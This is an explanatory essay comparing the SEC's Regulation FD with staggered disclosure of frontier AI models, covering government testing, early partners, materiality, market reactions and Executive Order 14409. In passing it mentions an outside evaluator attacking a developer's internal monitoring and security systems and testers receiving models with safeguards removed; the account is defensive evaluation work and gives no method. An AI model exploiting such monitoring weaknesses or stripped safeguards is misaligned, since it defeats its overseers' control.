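# Regulation FD and the Staggered Disclosure of Frontier AI Models: Who May Be Told First

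## What Regulation FD does and how AI models reach different audiences

Regulation FD (short for "fair disclosure") is a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. It took effect on 23 October 2000. Under the rule, if a publicly traded company (an "issuer") shares important unpublished news with stock analysts or large investors, it must tell the public at the same time.

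Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often let some outsiders use or learn about a model before the public does. By the time Anthropic or OpenAI puts such a model on general sale, a government body may have tested it, an outside research group may have written a report on it, and selected organisations may already be using it. In any industry, selective disclosure means giving important nonpublic information to some outsiders but not to the public. Staggered disclosure means that a developer plans for different audiences to get a model, or news about it, at different times. An early recipient is any outsider who gets the model or the news before the public, and its head start is the time it has before public disclosure.

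### Private guidance in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American law required companies to file quarterly and annual reports, plus notices of certain events. Between filings, management could choose when to announce other important developments. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (1999), which proposed Regulation FD, pointed out that management also chose who heard first.

Selective disclosure usually involved quarterly earnings. Analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts of a company's profit, and the share price tends to jump or drop when the actual figure differs from them. A finance chief who expected a bad quarter could phone a few analysts, or hold a conference call closed to ordinary shareholders and the press, and "guide" the forecasts down before the announcement. Those analysts' clients could then sell while the price was still high.

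Nobody knows how common selective disclosure was. In a 1998 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body for people who handle companies' dealings with shareholders, 26% of responding companies said they practised some form of it. The true share may well have been higher, since companies were reporting on practices they might be embarrassed to admit. Trading data provide stronger evidence. In a 1999 study that the SEC cited, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Douglas Skinner examined trading in companies' shares during and just after their conference calls with analysts. Trading volume rose, prices swung more, and the average trade got bigger. Small investors do not place big trades, so the researchers concluded that important information was reaching a subset of large investors, who acted on it before the rest of the market had it.

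### Why insider-trading law did not settle the matter

It was unclear whether existing law allowed this. Many of the individual investors who later wrote to the SEC believed that it did, and were surprised.

Insider-trading law in the United States grew out of Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud, and judges supplied most of the detail. In a 1968 case about the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, a federal appeals court appeared to require that traders have equal access to corporate information. On that view, an executive who tipped off an analyst risked a fraud charge. The executive could still share small, unimportant facts for the analyst to piece together, and in 1977 one judge compared a meeting between the two to a "fencing match conducted on a tightrope". The Supreme Court narrowed the equal-access idea in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), holding that trading on nonpublic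 information is fraud only if the trader breaches a duty arising from a relationship of trust.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied that reasoning to tips in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Raymond Dirks analysed insurance companies for institutional investors. In March 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding of America, which sold life insurance and mutual funds, told him that the company had vastly overstated its assets and that regulators had done nothing about similar complaints from employees. Dirks went to Los Angeles and interviewed staff, some of whom confirmed the story. He pressed the *Wall Street Journal* to print it, but the paper's local bureau chief declined because he feared a libel suit. Meanwhile, Dirks talked openly to clients and other investors, including five investment advisers who sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities.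 Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to under $15, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and California's insurance authorities seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud.

The SEC censured Dirks for passing the news to people who traded on it. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It held that a person who receives a tip takes on a duty not to trade only if the insider breached a duty to shareholders by giving it and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. Whether the insider breached that duty depends largely on whether he stood to gain personally from the disclosure, for example through money or a reputation that would bring future earnings. Dirks's source gained nothing and wanted the fraud exposed, so he breached no duty to shareholders and Dirks took on none.

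Under *Dirks*, it is hard to say what a finance chief gains if he guides analysts towards the right number because he thinks that is his job. He receives no money, and he may sincerely believe that a smooth share price serves his shareholders. The SEC tried to get around this difficulty in 1991 by alleging that an executive, Phillip Stevens, had tipped analysts to protect his own reputation, but Stevens settled and no court properly tested the theory. Very few cases against analysts followed. Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, uses the drafting history of the opinion to argue that Justice Powell, who wrote it, meant the main test to be whether the insider received cash or something else of value within a short time. On this reading, a gift of information would only allow a court to infer a benefit, and Vollmer thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to give gifts more weight in the later case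 of *Salman*. If Vollmer is right, private earnings guidance lay even further outside the law of fraud than most lawyers assumed.

The selective disclosure in *Dirks* brought down a massive fraud at Equity Funding that regulators had missed, although the SEC had received allegations about the company's accounts as early as 1971. It also let a handful of professionals sell their holdings to buyers who knew nothing about the fraud. The majority gave most weight to the disclosure's role in ending the fraud. It worried that a stricter rule would discourage analysts from investigating, and it thought that what they find, by its nature, "cannot be made simultaneously available" to all shareholders.

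### The rule

By 1999, companies could stream a call over the internet or post a notice on a website, and the SEC argued that they no longer needed analysts to carry their news to the market. The SEC also used its separate power to require disclosures from issuers, instead of asking courts to widen the definition of fraud again.

The SEC's December 1999 proposal would have covered important news given to "any person or persons outside the issuer", unless that person owed the company a duty of confidence or had agreed to keep the news confidential. It drew nearly 6,000 comment letters, most of them from individual investors, who almost uniformly supported the rule. Brokers, lawyers and companies mostly agreed that selective disclosure was wrong, but many objected to the proposed remedy. Some predicted that executives would stop talking, and others complained that such a broad rule would interfere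 with everyday dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators. The SEC conceded this last point. Its *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted the final rule that August, limited the rule to disclosures to people likely to trade on the news or to advise others who would.

The final rule has four parts, and it applies only when all of the first three are present:

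1. An issuer, or a person acting for it, makes the disclosure. That means senior officials and employees who regularly deal with market professionals or shareholders. A shop manager who tells a curious analyst that business is slow does not ordinarily trigger the rule.
2. The disclosure contains material nonpublic information, which is roughly news that investors generally do not yet have and that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.
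3. The recipient is one of the "enumerated persons": brokers and dealers, investment advisers and large institutional managers, investment companies and hedge funds, and any shareholder who can be expected to trade on the news.
4. The issuer must then make the same information public, simultaneously if it disclosed on purpose and promptly if it did not. It can file a form with the SEC or use another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release.

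Suppose analysts expect a retailer to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, and its finance chief knows the figure will be 80 cents. She may wait until the scheduled announcement or issue a press release this afternoon, but she may not privately tell one analyst that his forecast looks a bit high. The SEC also regards privately confirming a correct forecast as a likely violation. If she accidentally reveals the figure when answering an unexpected question, the company must tell everyone within 24 hours or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. That period begins when a senior official realises what has happened.

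The finance chief's first option, which is easy to overlook, is to keep the information private. Regulation FD allows this as long as the company also keeps the information from analysts. It is an equal-timing rule that governs the order in which audiences hear information and leaves the company to decide whether to disclose it. The rule also has deliberate gaps. Journalists, suppliers and government agencies are not on its list of enumerated persons, and even an analyst may hear early after expressly agreeing to keep the information confidential.

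### Two complaints

The SEC had two objections to selective disclosure. They usually turn up together, which makes them easy to confuse.

The SEC objected to selective disclosure partly because people who hear early can make a gain or avoid a loss at the expense of whoever is on the other side of the trade. Its concern was with advantages that come purely from access, which outsiders cannot reduce through diligence, and not with analysts who know more because they work harder. It also argued that investors who see a price move sharply and only later learn why will stop trusting the market.

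The other complaint is that managers who may disclose news selectively can use it to reward analysts who write favourably about the company and shut out those who do not. In one survey that the SEC cited, nearly a third of 272 large American companies said they would cut back communication and access after an analyst told clients to sell their shares. A count of 27,700 analyst reports in October 1999 found that nearly 70% recommended buying and just under 1% recommended selling. These ratings are weaker evidence of pressure from managers than they seem, because brokerage firms also wanted investment-banking work from the companies they covered, and that alone would have discouraged negative ratings. The SEC also worried that managers had a reason to delay telling the public valuable news, since they could no longer use it to win favour once everyone had it.

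Selective disclosure raises two concerns, early trading and analysts' dependence on the company, and a remedy for one can leave the other in place. An analyst who promises not to trade on the information or pass it on can't profit from it, but he still needs the company's goodwill to keep his seat at the meeting and may write more favourably as a result. Choosing analysts by lottery removes that dependence, but the winners can still sell before other investors. Anyone designing a staggered release of an AI model has to check for both problems.

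### How an AI model reaches the public

A frontier model typically reaches five audiences in stages: the developer's own staff, a safety institute, independent evaluators, chosen partners, and the public. The stages overlap, and developers sometimes skip one.

A developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that precedes a model's use inside the company, as well as notes on models it has not released. Internal use can be valuable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those models, while still in prerelease testing, helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Such use is not selective disclosure, because employees are not outsiders, but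 it means a developer knows its model well and has benefited from it before anyone else has seen it.

A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute is given access to a model, often before release, and produces test results, some of which the developer later publishes. When Anthropic described its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026, it included results from the UK institute's cyber range, a mock computer network in which testers see how far a model can get as an attacker. The institute can do this testing only if the developer agrees. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, and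 that this had caused some concern in the UK government. Two months later, the published documentation for Mythos 5.2 again included testing by the institute.

Independent evaluators do similar work from outside government. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, contributed a report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2. An evaluator with early access can also give the public findings to compare with the developer's own account, which would otherwise be nearly all that critics had. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds for autonomy, citing a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

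Partners are organisations that the developer picks to use the model, or its most sensitive abilities, before general release. OpenAI announced in *path to astra* that it would open advanced cybersecurity work with its Astra model first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Executive Order 14409 provides for such partners when a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

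Anthropic gives different audiences different safeguards as well as different access dates. Its Fable and Mythos models are the same underlying system. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos permits more of those tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations, although all its enterprise customers can use a security product that draws on the model's abilities. The public may never get the version that vetted users have, so "head start" does not describe their access well.

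General release comes last, usually with a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre that compared several system cards, describes them as technical reports on how an AI system is developed, evaluated and deployed. Most readers first learn from the card what the earlier audiences found. The developer writes the card, and so decides how much of the outside testing to include and at what length.

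### Results, access and discoveries

An early recipient may get information about a model, such as its scores on a test of hacking skill, or access to the model itself. It may also get a discovery that somebody made with the model, which need not be about AI.

Information about a model, like an earnings figure, is easy to copy and impossible to take back. Access is easier to control, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor what a user does, limit it or cut it off. Access also gives a partner more than information does. The partner can run its own tests and make its own discoveries, and the developer may not hear about either. Discoveries last longest, because someone who has learned of a flaw in a widely used program can exploit or repair it long after losing access to the model used to find it.

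The clearest example so far is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) issued with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. Researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before telling the public, they promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies then disclosed that the weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat, and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and did not name the affected algorithms. Nobody has said when the public will get these details.

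Just over four months earlier, Anthropic had published similar work immediately. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put no one in immediate danger. The companies judged the danger from the December findings to be real enough to withhold the details.

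Holding back also had drawbacks. The government made its announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies made theirs, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Anyone who knew of the findings beforehand therefore had information that could move prices, as the favoured analyst did in 1999. But Regulation FD covers information about an issuer or its securities, and it is not obvious that a flaw in the world's encryption counts as such information.

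The SEC's complaint about favour has a parallel in AI testing. A developer that can decline a test can, in principle, choose its testers, much as companies once chose which analysts to invite, though there is no evidence that Anthropic had any such motive in September. But the analysts of the 1990s worked for their clients, while a safety institute or a team repairing encryption is supposed to work for everyone, including people who have not yet been told. It is therefore unclear whether the case against selective disclosure applies when the early audience is there to protect the public.

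## Deciding which information must reach everyone at once

Most of what a company tells outsiders could reach the public late, or never, without hurting anyone. Before a developer plans whom to tell first, it has to identify the information for which the order matters. Securities lawyers do this with the concept of materiality, which courts developed in disputes about shareholder votes and mergers, and which the SEC adopted unchanged for Regulation FD.

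### The reasonable investor

The usual definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder, Northway, sued, partly because the statement had not mentioned that National's president also chaired TSC's board.

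The appeals court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because almost anything might matter to somebody, and managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A reasonable investor must see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, but it need not change the vote.

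In Northway's case, the mix already included the statement's disclosures that National owned about a third of the company, that nobody else held more than 10%, and that half the directors were National's nominees. The Court therefore could not say that the chairman's identity was so obviously important that reasonable people would have to agree on it, and it refused to decide the point without a trial. The Court added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if it had hidden the 34% stake and the five nominees.

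### Events that may never happen

Twelve years later, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test from shareholder votes to securities trading. The company, Basic, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations, then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure, because many talks collapse.

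The Court rejected that cut-off. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability, balanced against how much it would matter to the company. Even early takeover talks that will probably fail can be material, because a takeover is the most important thing that can happen to a small company.

Suppose a developer has an unannounced model that is good at finding software flaws. The model has a 40% chance of cutting the value of a listed security vendor by 10%, and a 60% chance of making no difference. The expected loss is 0.40 × 10% = 4%, or $800 million for a vendor worth $20 billion. Most people would want to know that before buying the shares. If the chance were only 1%, the expected loss would be 0.1%, much smaller than ordinary daily price movements. But a 5% chance of losing 80% also gives an expected loss of 4%, so a remote possibility can matter as much as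 a likelier one if the potential loss is large enough.

The total mix matters when investors already suspect something. If the share price reflects a 30% chance of the same 10% loss, it is about 3% lower, and learning that the true chance is 40% lowers it by only about one more percentage point. The Court did no such arithmetic in *Basic* and named no percentage at which information becomes material.

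Regulation FD might not apply to this example, because the developer makes the disclosure but the vendor's shares are at risk. A listed developer that told a hedge fund about the model would break the rule only if the news were also material to the developer's own shares.

Two other points in *Basic* are useful for staggered disclosure. Companies often have good reasons to keep merger talks quiet, such as avoiding a bidding war, but the Court held that these reasons affect whether a company has a duty to disclose, not how important the information is. The Court also declined to set a special standard of materiality for news given to a favoured few, though it accepted that trading by insiders can suggest that news is material.

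### Seven kinds of event, and the analyst's mosaic

When the SEC proposed Regulation FD, many companies and securities lawyers complained that an executive cannot apply such a vague test in the middle of a conversation. They asked for a numerical threshold or a closed list. The SEC refused, quoting the Supreme Court's view that any fixed rule would cover too much or too little. It did name seven kinds of event that companies should review carefully:

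1. earnings;
2. mergers, acquisitions, joint ventures and changes in assets;
3. new products or discoveries, and developments with customers or suppliers;
4. changes in control or management;
5. a change of auditor, or notice that the company can no longer rely on an audit report;
6. events affecting the company's securities, such as a default or a stock split;
7. bankruptcy or receivership.

Nothing on the list is automatically material. A new AI model is a new product, but a small update to an existing one may not matter to investors. Executives also have some room for error, because the SEC can bring a case only against someone who knew that the information was material and nonpublic or was reckless in not knowing. A mistake about materiality is reckless only if no reasonable person would have made it in the circumstances. An off-the-cuff answer gets more leeway than a prepared statement.

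The rule also leaves analysts free to draw conclusions from minor details. Suppose a retailer's finance chief mentions to an analyst that the company has postponed repainting its warehouses. The remark would mean little to an ordinary investor, but an analyst who has spent weeks counting delivery lorries may realise that sales are falling. The finance chief has done nothing wrong, because materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would make of the remark, and the analyst reached his conclusion through his own research. The SEC calls the result a "mosaic" and did not want to discourage it. However, the finance chief may not disclose a material figure, such as quarterly profit, by splitting it into pieces that look harmless. The line between the two is hard to draw. In *SEC v. Siebel Systems*, a court dismissed the SEC's case, which depended on a close reading of an executive's private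 remarks.

### Five uses of model information

One test is enough for Regulation FD because it deals with only one use of information, trading. Someone who hears early about an AI model can trade on the news, but can also use it to compete, attack somebody, defend themselves or others, or hold the developer to account. The table gives rough answers for five kinds of unpublished information.

| Unpublished information | Trade | Compete | Attack | Defend | Hold to account |
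|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date and price | Yes | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Details of an unrepaired software flaw | Yes, in the software maker's shares | Little | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Where the model's safeguards fail | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of computing power spent on internal AI research | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Yes |

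The last row comes from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the information that developers hold about models used inside their own companies. From a sharp rise in the computing power that a developer devotes to internal use, a regulator can learn that the company is automating its own research. Competitors would learn the same thing and might speed up in response. Failures in safeguards pose a different problem. David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic needed the details to fix them, but an intruder could have used the same details to exploit them, and an outsider might reasonably ask why the company had missed them.

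A dangerous-capability result can fall under every heading. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in the spring of 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could have solved a year earlier, and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. An investor could read those figures as a reason to sell security companies, and a rival developer could treat them as a target. A criminal would learn which sort of tool to steal or wait for, although the scores alone would not help him break into anything. A hospital could update its software sooner, and a legislator could ask how Anthropic was guarding the model.

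*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence of what early recipients did with the model itself. It compares large American companies that had early access to Mythos with Chinese companies that could not get it. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese group, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a base of 1.4%. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws and did not have Mythos, found fewer flaws in those American companies' code and moved to other companies' products. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the recipients and China has different disclosure rules, but it suggests that an early release can both help defenders and put people without access at a disadvantage, even when nobody uses it to attack.

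### How share prices reacted in 2026

Trading is the easiest of the five uses to study because price records are public. On Friday 20 February 2026, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws and suggests repairs. Shares in security companies fell that day and again on Monday, when CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% and Netskope and Tenable each lost 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Palo Alto Networks also fell, but Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributed part of its drop to weak results published a few days earlier.

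Shares in companies that maintain old business software also fell on Monday 23 February. Anthropic had been promoting its models as a way to modernise such software, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured the effect on eight of these companies, including IBM and Accenture. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, their shares did 6.4% worse than predicted from the shares of a comparison group of software companies. Counting from the 24th, the shortfall was 0.9%. Most of it therefore came on the Monday, during the sell-off in security shares, so it is hard to say which news investors were reacting to.

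The first reports of Mythos appeared in late March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post publicly accessible. The draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". ShareCompare (2026) reported that by 15:15 GMT on Friday 27 March, shares in CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3%. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported falls of between 5% and 11% at seven security companies. Anyone who had read the draft a day earlier and shorted $1 million of Tenable stock would have gained about $83,000 by that afternoon, before costs.

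Some people probably did know earlier. According to Mosk, Anthropic's launch partners were already using Mythos in March, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were both launch partners. Staff at those two companies may have known about the model before the investors who were selling the companies' shares. These accounts contain no suggestion that anyone traded on the knowledge, but the companies best placed to use a cyber model defensively may also be the ones whose share prices it will move, and a developer should consider this when choosing early recipients.

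Shares in two Chinese AI developers fell much further in July, around a rival's release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and between market close on the 15th and the 17th, Zhipu AI fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Nvidia fell 4.6%. Taboga (2026) compares this launch with that of DeepSeek R1 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, but declines to treat these falls as effects of Kimi K3 because it was earnings season, investors were already marking down semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

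Researchers try to address such problems with event studies, which estimate how a share normally behaves and then test whether its return around a dated announcement was unusual. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that the method works only if the window is too short to contain other important news, and that it measures the cost investors expect, which may differ from the actual cost. Investors may have been wrong on 27 March. Analysts at Berenberg thought the functions under discussion were not new in principle, and *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported a view from the investment bank Stephens that a model like Mythos could increase cyber threats instead of reducing the need for security products.

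AI news does not always push prices down. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models and found that the shares most exposed to AI did better around those dates than the least exposed. A small reaction does not prove that news was immaterial. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 security incidents that companies had declared material. The average return was −3.07%, but the standard deviation was 9.36 percentage points, so quite a few shares probably rose.

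These studies are good evidence that people who learn about an AI model early can make money, often by trading shares in a company other than its developer, but they don't reliably measure how dangerous the model is.

### Whether investors are the right yardstick

Investors care about harm their company will pay for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a test method has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs hospitals and other strangers $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million. If courts would make the developer pay only a hundredth of the damage, its shareholders expect to lose $5 million. For a developer worth $300 billion, that is less than 0.002% of its value, so a reasonable investor could ignore a risk that a reasonable hospital director could not.

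Market data loosely fit this argument. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted shares by how closely they had moved with news about four kinds of AI risk, then compared their returns over the following month. For three of the four, it found no clear sign that investors had priced the risk. Because the study used monthly returns, a dramatic safety result could still move a share price on the day it is disclosed. A test based on what matters to investors would also cover much that is unrelated to safety, such as a launch date, and it makes little sense for a developer with no traded shares.

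Investor materiality covers some safety information. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from its product could not be material unless they were statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the case. The same reasoning suits AI testing, where results often come from a few attempts. Three successful attacks out of ten is a small sample, but it would still worry anyone who runs a corporate network. However, drug injuries matter to investors largely because they threaten sales and bring lawsuits. A dangerous AI capability may do neither, and may even attract customers.

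The better course is to keep the structure of the *TSC* test and change the person in it. The Court first wrote the test for shareholders deciding how to vote, and extending it to people deciding whether to trade took one sentence in *Basic*. Nothing in its logic requires the decision to be financial. For AI models, the replacement could read as follows:

> Unpublished information about a model is significant if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person whom the model could affect would consider it important in deciding what to do, given what is already public.

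That person might be deciding whether to sell a share, install an update, buy the model, or support a law. Where the consequences are uncertain, the developer weighs their probability against their magnitude, as in *Basic*, but counts losses to everyone. By default, significant information goes to everyone at once. A developer that wants to tell some outsiders sooner has to give a reason, and the strongest is that immediate publication would help attackers more than their targets. Wanting to avoid embarrassment or please a customer would not justify early disclosure to some outsiders, nor would it make the information insignificant.

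This test is vaguer than the one it replaces. Investors share an interest in the value of their shares, but a frontier model could affect nearly everybody, and people want different things. Developers might respond by releasing the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court feared in 1976. Requiring a substantial likelihood would help, as would a list of things to review, like the SEC's seven. The list might start with dangerous-capability results, safeguard failures, serious incidents, and large changes in how a developer uses its models internally.

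Developers can often separate the part of a result that the public needs from the part that an attacker needs. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Under that approach, when the first partners got access to Mythos, its developer would have announced that a model with these abilities existed, but withheld the flaws it had found until they were repaired. An announcement in early March might have encouraged thieves and rivals a few weeks sooner, but it would have spared investors from learning about the model through a leak.

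The mosaic allowance needs more care. Securities regulators let a skilled analyst see more in a remark than an ordinary investor would because his work makes prices more accurate, but a skilled attacker who works out a flaw from a harmless-looking hint does damage. A developer deciding whether a detail is safe to share should therefore imagine an expert reader with bad intentions. This is one reason to withhold even the names of the affected algorithms, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

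## Deciding whether governments may be told first

Government officials are often the first outsiders to hear about a model. Regulation FD lets companies give officials important financial news early, and the SEC's reasons for allowing this help distinguish harmless early disclosure from the harmful kind.

### Why Regulation FD leaves government agencies alone

The SEC's 1999 proposal covered disclosures to almost anyone outside the company, so a drug maker that privately warned a safety regulator about a contaminated batch might have had to issue a press release at the same time. News organisations and credit-rating agencies asked the SEC to exempt disclosures made to them.

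The final rule covers only recipients who are likely to trade on the news or advise others on trading. Three of its four classes of enumerated persons are market professionals, and the fourth is any holder of the company's securities who will foreseeably trade. A regulator reading a company's confidential figures does not normally belong to any of these classes, and the SEC said it did not want the list to interfere with communications to government agencies.

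But the exemption depends on what the agency is likely to do. American securities law counts a government as a "person", so a ministry that owned shares in an AI developer and was likely to sell them would appear to fall into the fourth class. This is less far-fetched than it was in 2000, since the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

The SEC also let companies give credit-rating agencies material information early, provided that the information was solely for the purpose of a rating and the agency published its ratings. The SEC reasoned that rating agencies, like journalists, exist to inform the public, and it knew of no case in which one had been involved in selective disclosure. Congress made the SEC remove this exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis, but the publication requirement is still a sensible one to borrow. A safety institute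 that publishes its conclusions about a model meets it, while an intelligence agency that classifies them does not.

A developer that shows a model to a government first does nothing that Regulation FD was written to prevent, as long as officials use their head start to test, warn and defend. The justification fails if they can exploit what they learn, and they have more ways to do so than an analyst. An official can buy shares or tip off a friend, and a government can also use an unpatched software flaw to break into foreign networks, or help its own country's companies at the expense of others.

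The SEC's complaint about favour also applies here, but with the roles reversed. Analysts in the 1990s worried about losing access to the company, whereas a developer that wants government contracts may worry about displeasing the officials who ask to see its models.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The American safety institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the institute now has agreements with five of the largest American developers.

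Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the three new agreements to 5 May 2026. They cover research and testing before and after release. Developers may also supply models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. Testing the model without safeguards can show what it could do for someone who stole it or found a way around the refusals. The government may therefore receive a more dangerous version of the model than the public will, and a leak from the tester could do more harm than a leak from an ordinary customer.

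The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. Leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to work with governments on testing before release, but no British law requires them to. Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026 and to change its mind with Mythos 5.2. Access by consent is less reliable than a legal right, and it may make officials cautious about criticising a company whose next model they hope to test. But the public does benefit from the institute's early access through the test results it publishes.

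### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for early access. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA handles civilian cyber defence. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI through NIST, only had to be consulted.

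The section has five working parts:

- Section 3(a) orders a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models pass it, after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- Section 3(b)(i) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
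- Section 3(b)(ii) lets the developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to appropriate rules on confidentiality, security and use.
- Section 3(b)(iii) lets the developer work with the government to choose those partners.
- Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

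Because the test is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, which reveals that it has a model that might qualify. The test in section 3(a) also measures only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall below the threshold, although officials might have at least as much reason to see it early.

Section 3(c) offers developers less protection than it seems to. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the president could issue another order. Section 5(c) also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could complain, but it could not base a lawsuit on the order.

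Still, the process is lighter than the one the administration first considered. According to The Next Web, the White House replaced a mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day one, and formal evaluation powers with collaboration. Critics doubt that the process is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. No developer is known to have faced a penalty for declining, so their objection is a prediction about how officials will behave. The prediction is plausible, because the government also buys AI systems and can put pressure on a company in other ways.

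### What officials can do with the time

Government officials can use a head start for work that nobody else can do as well. Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies on defending their systems. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, and distribute fixes. The section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need help.

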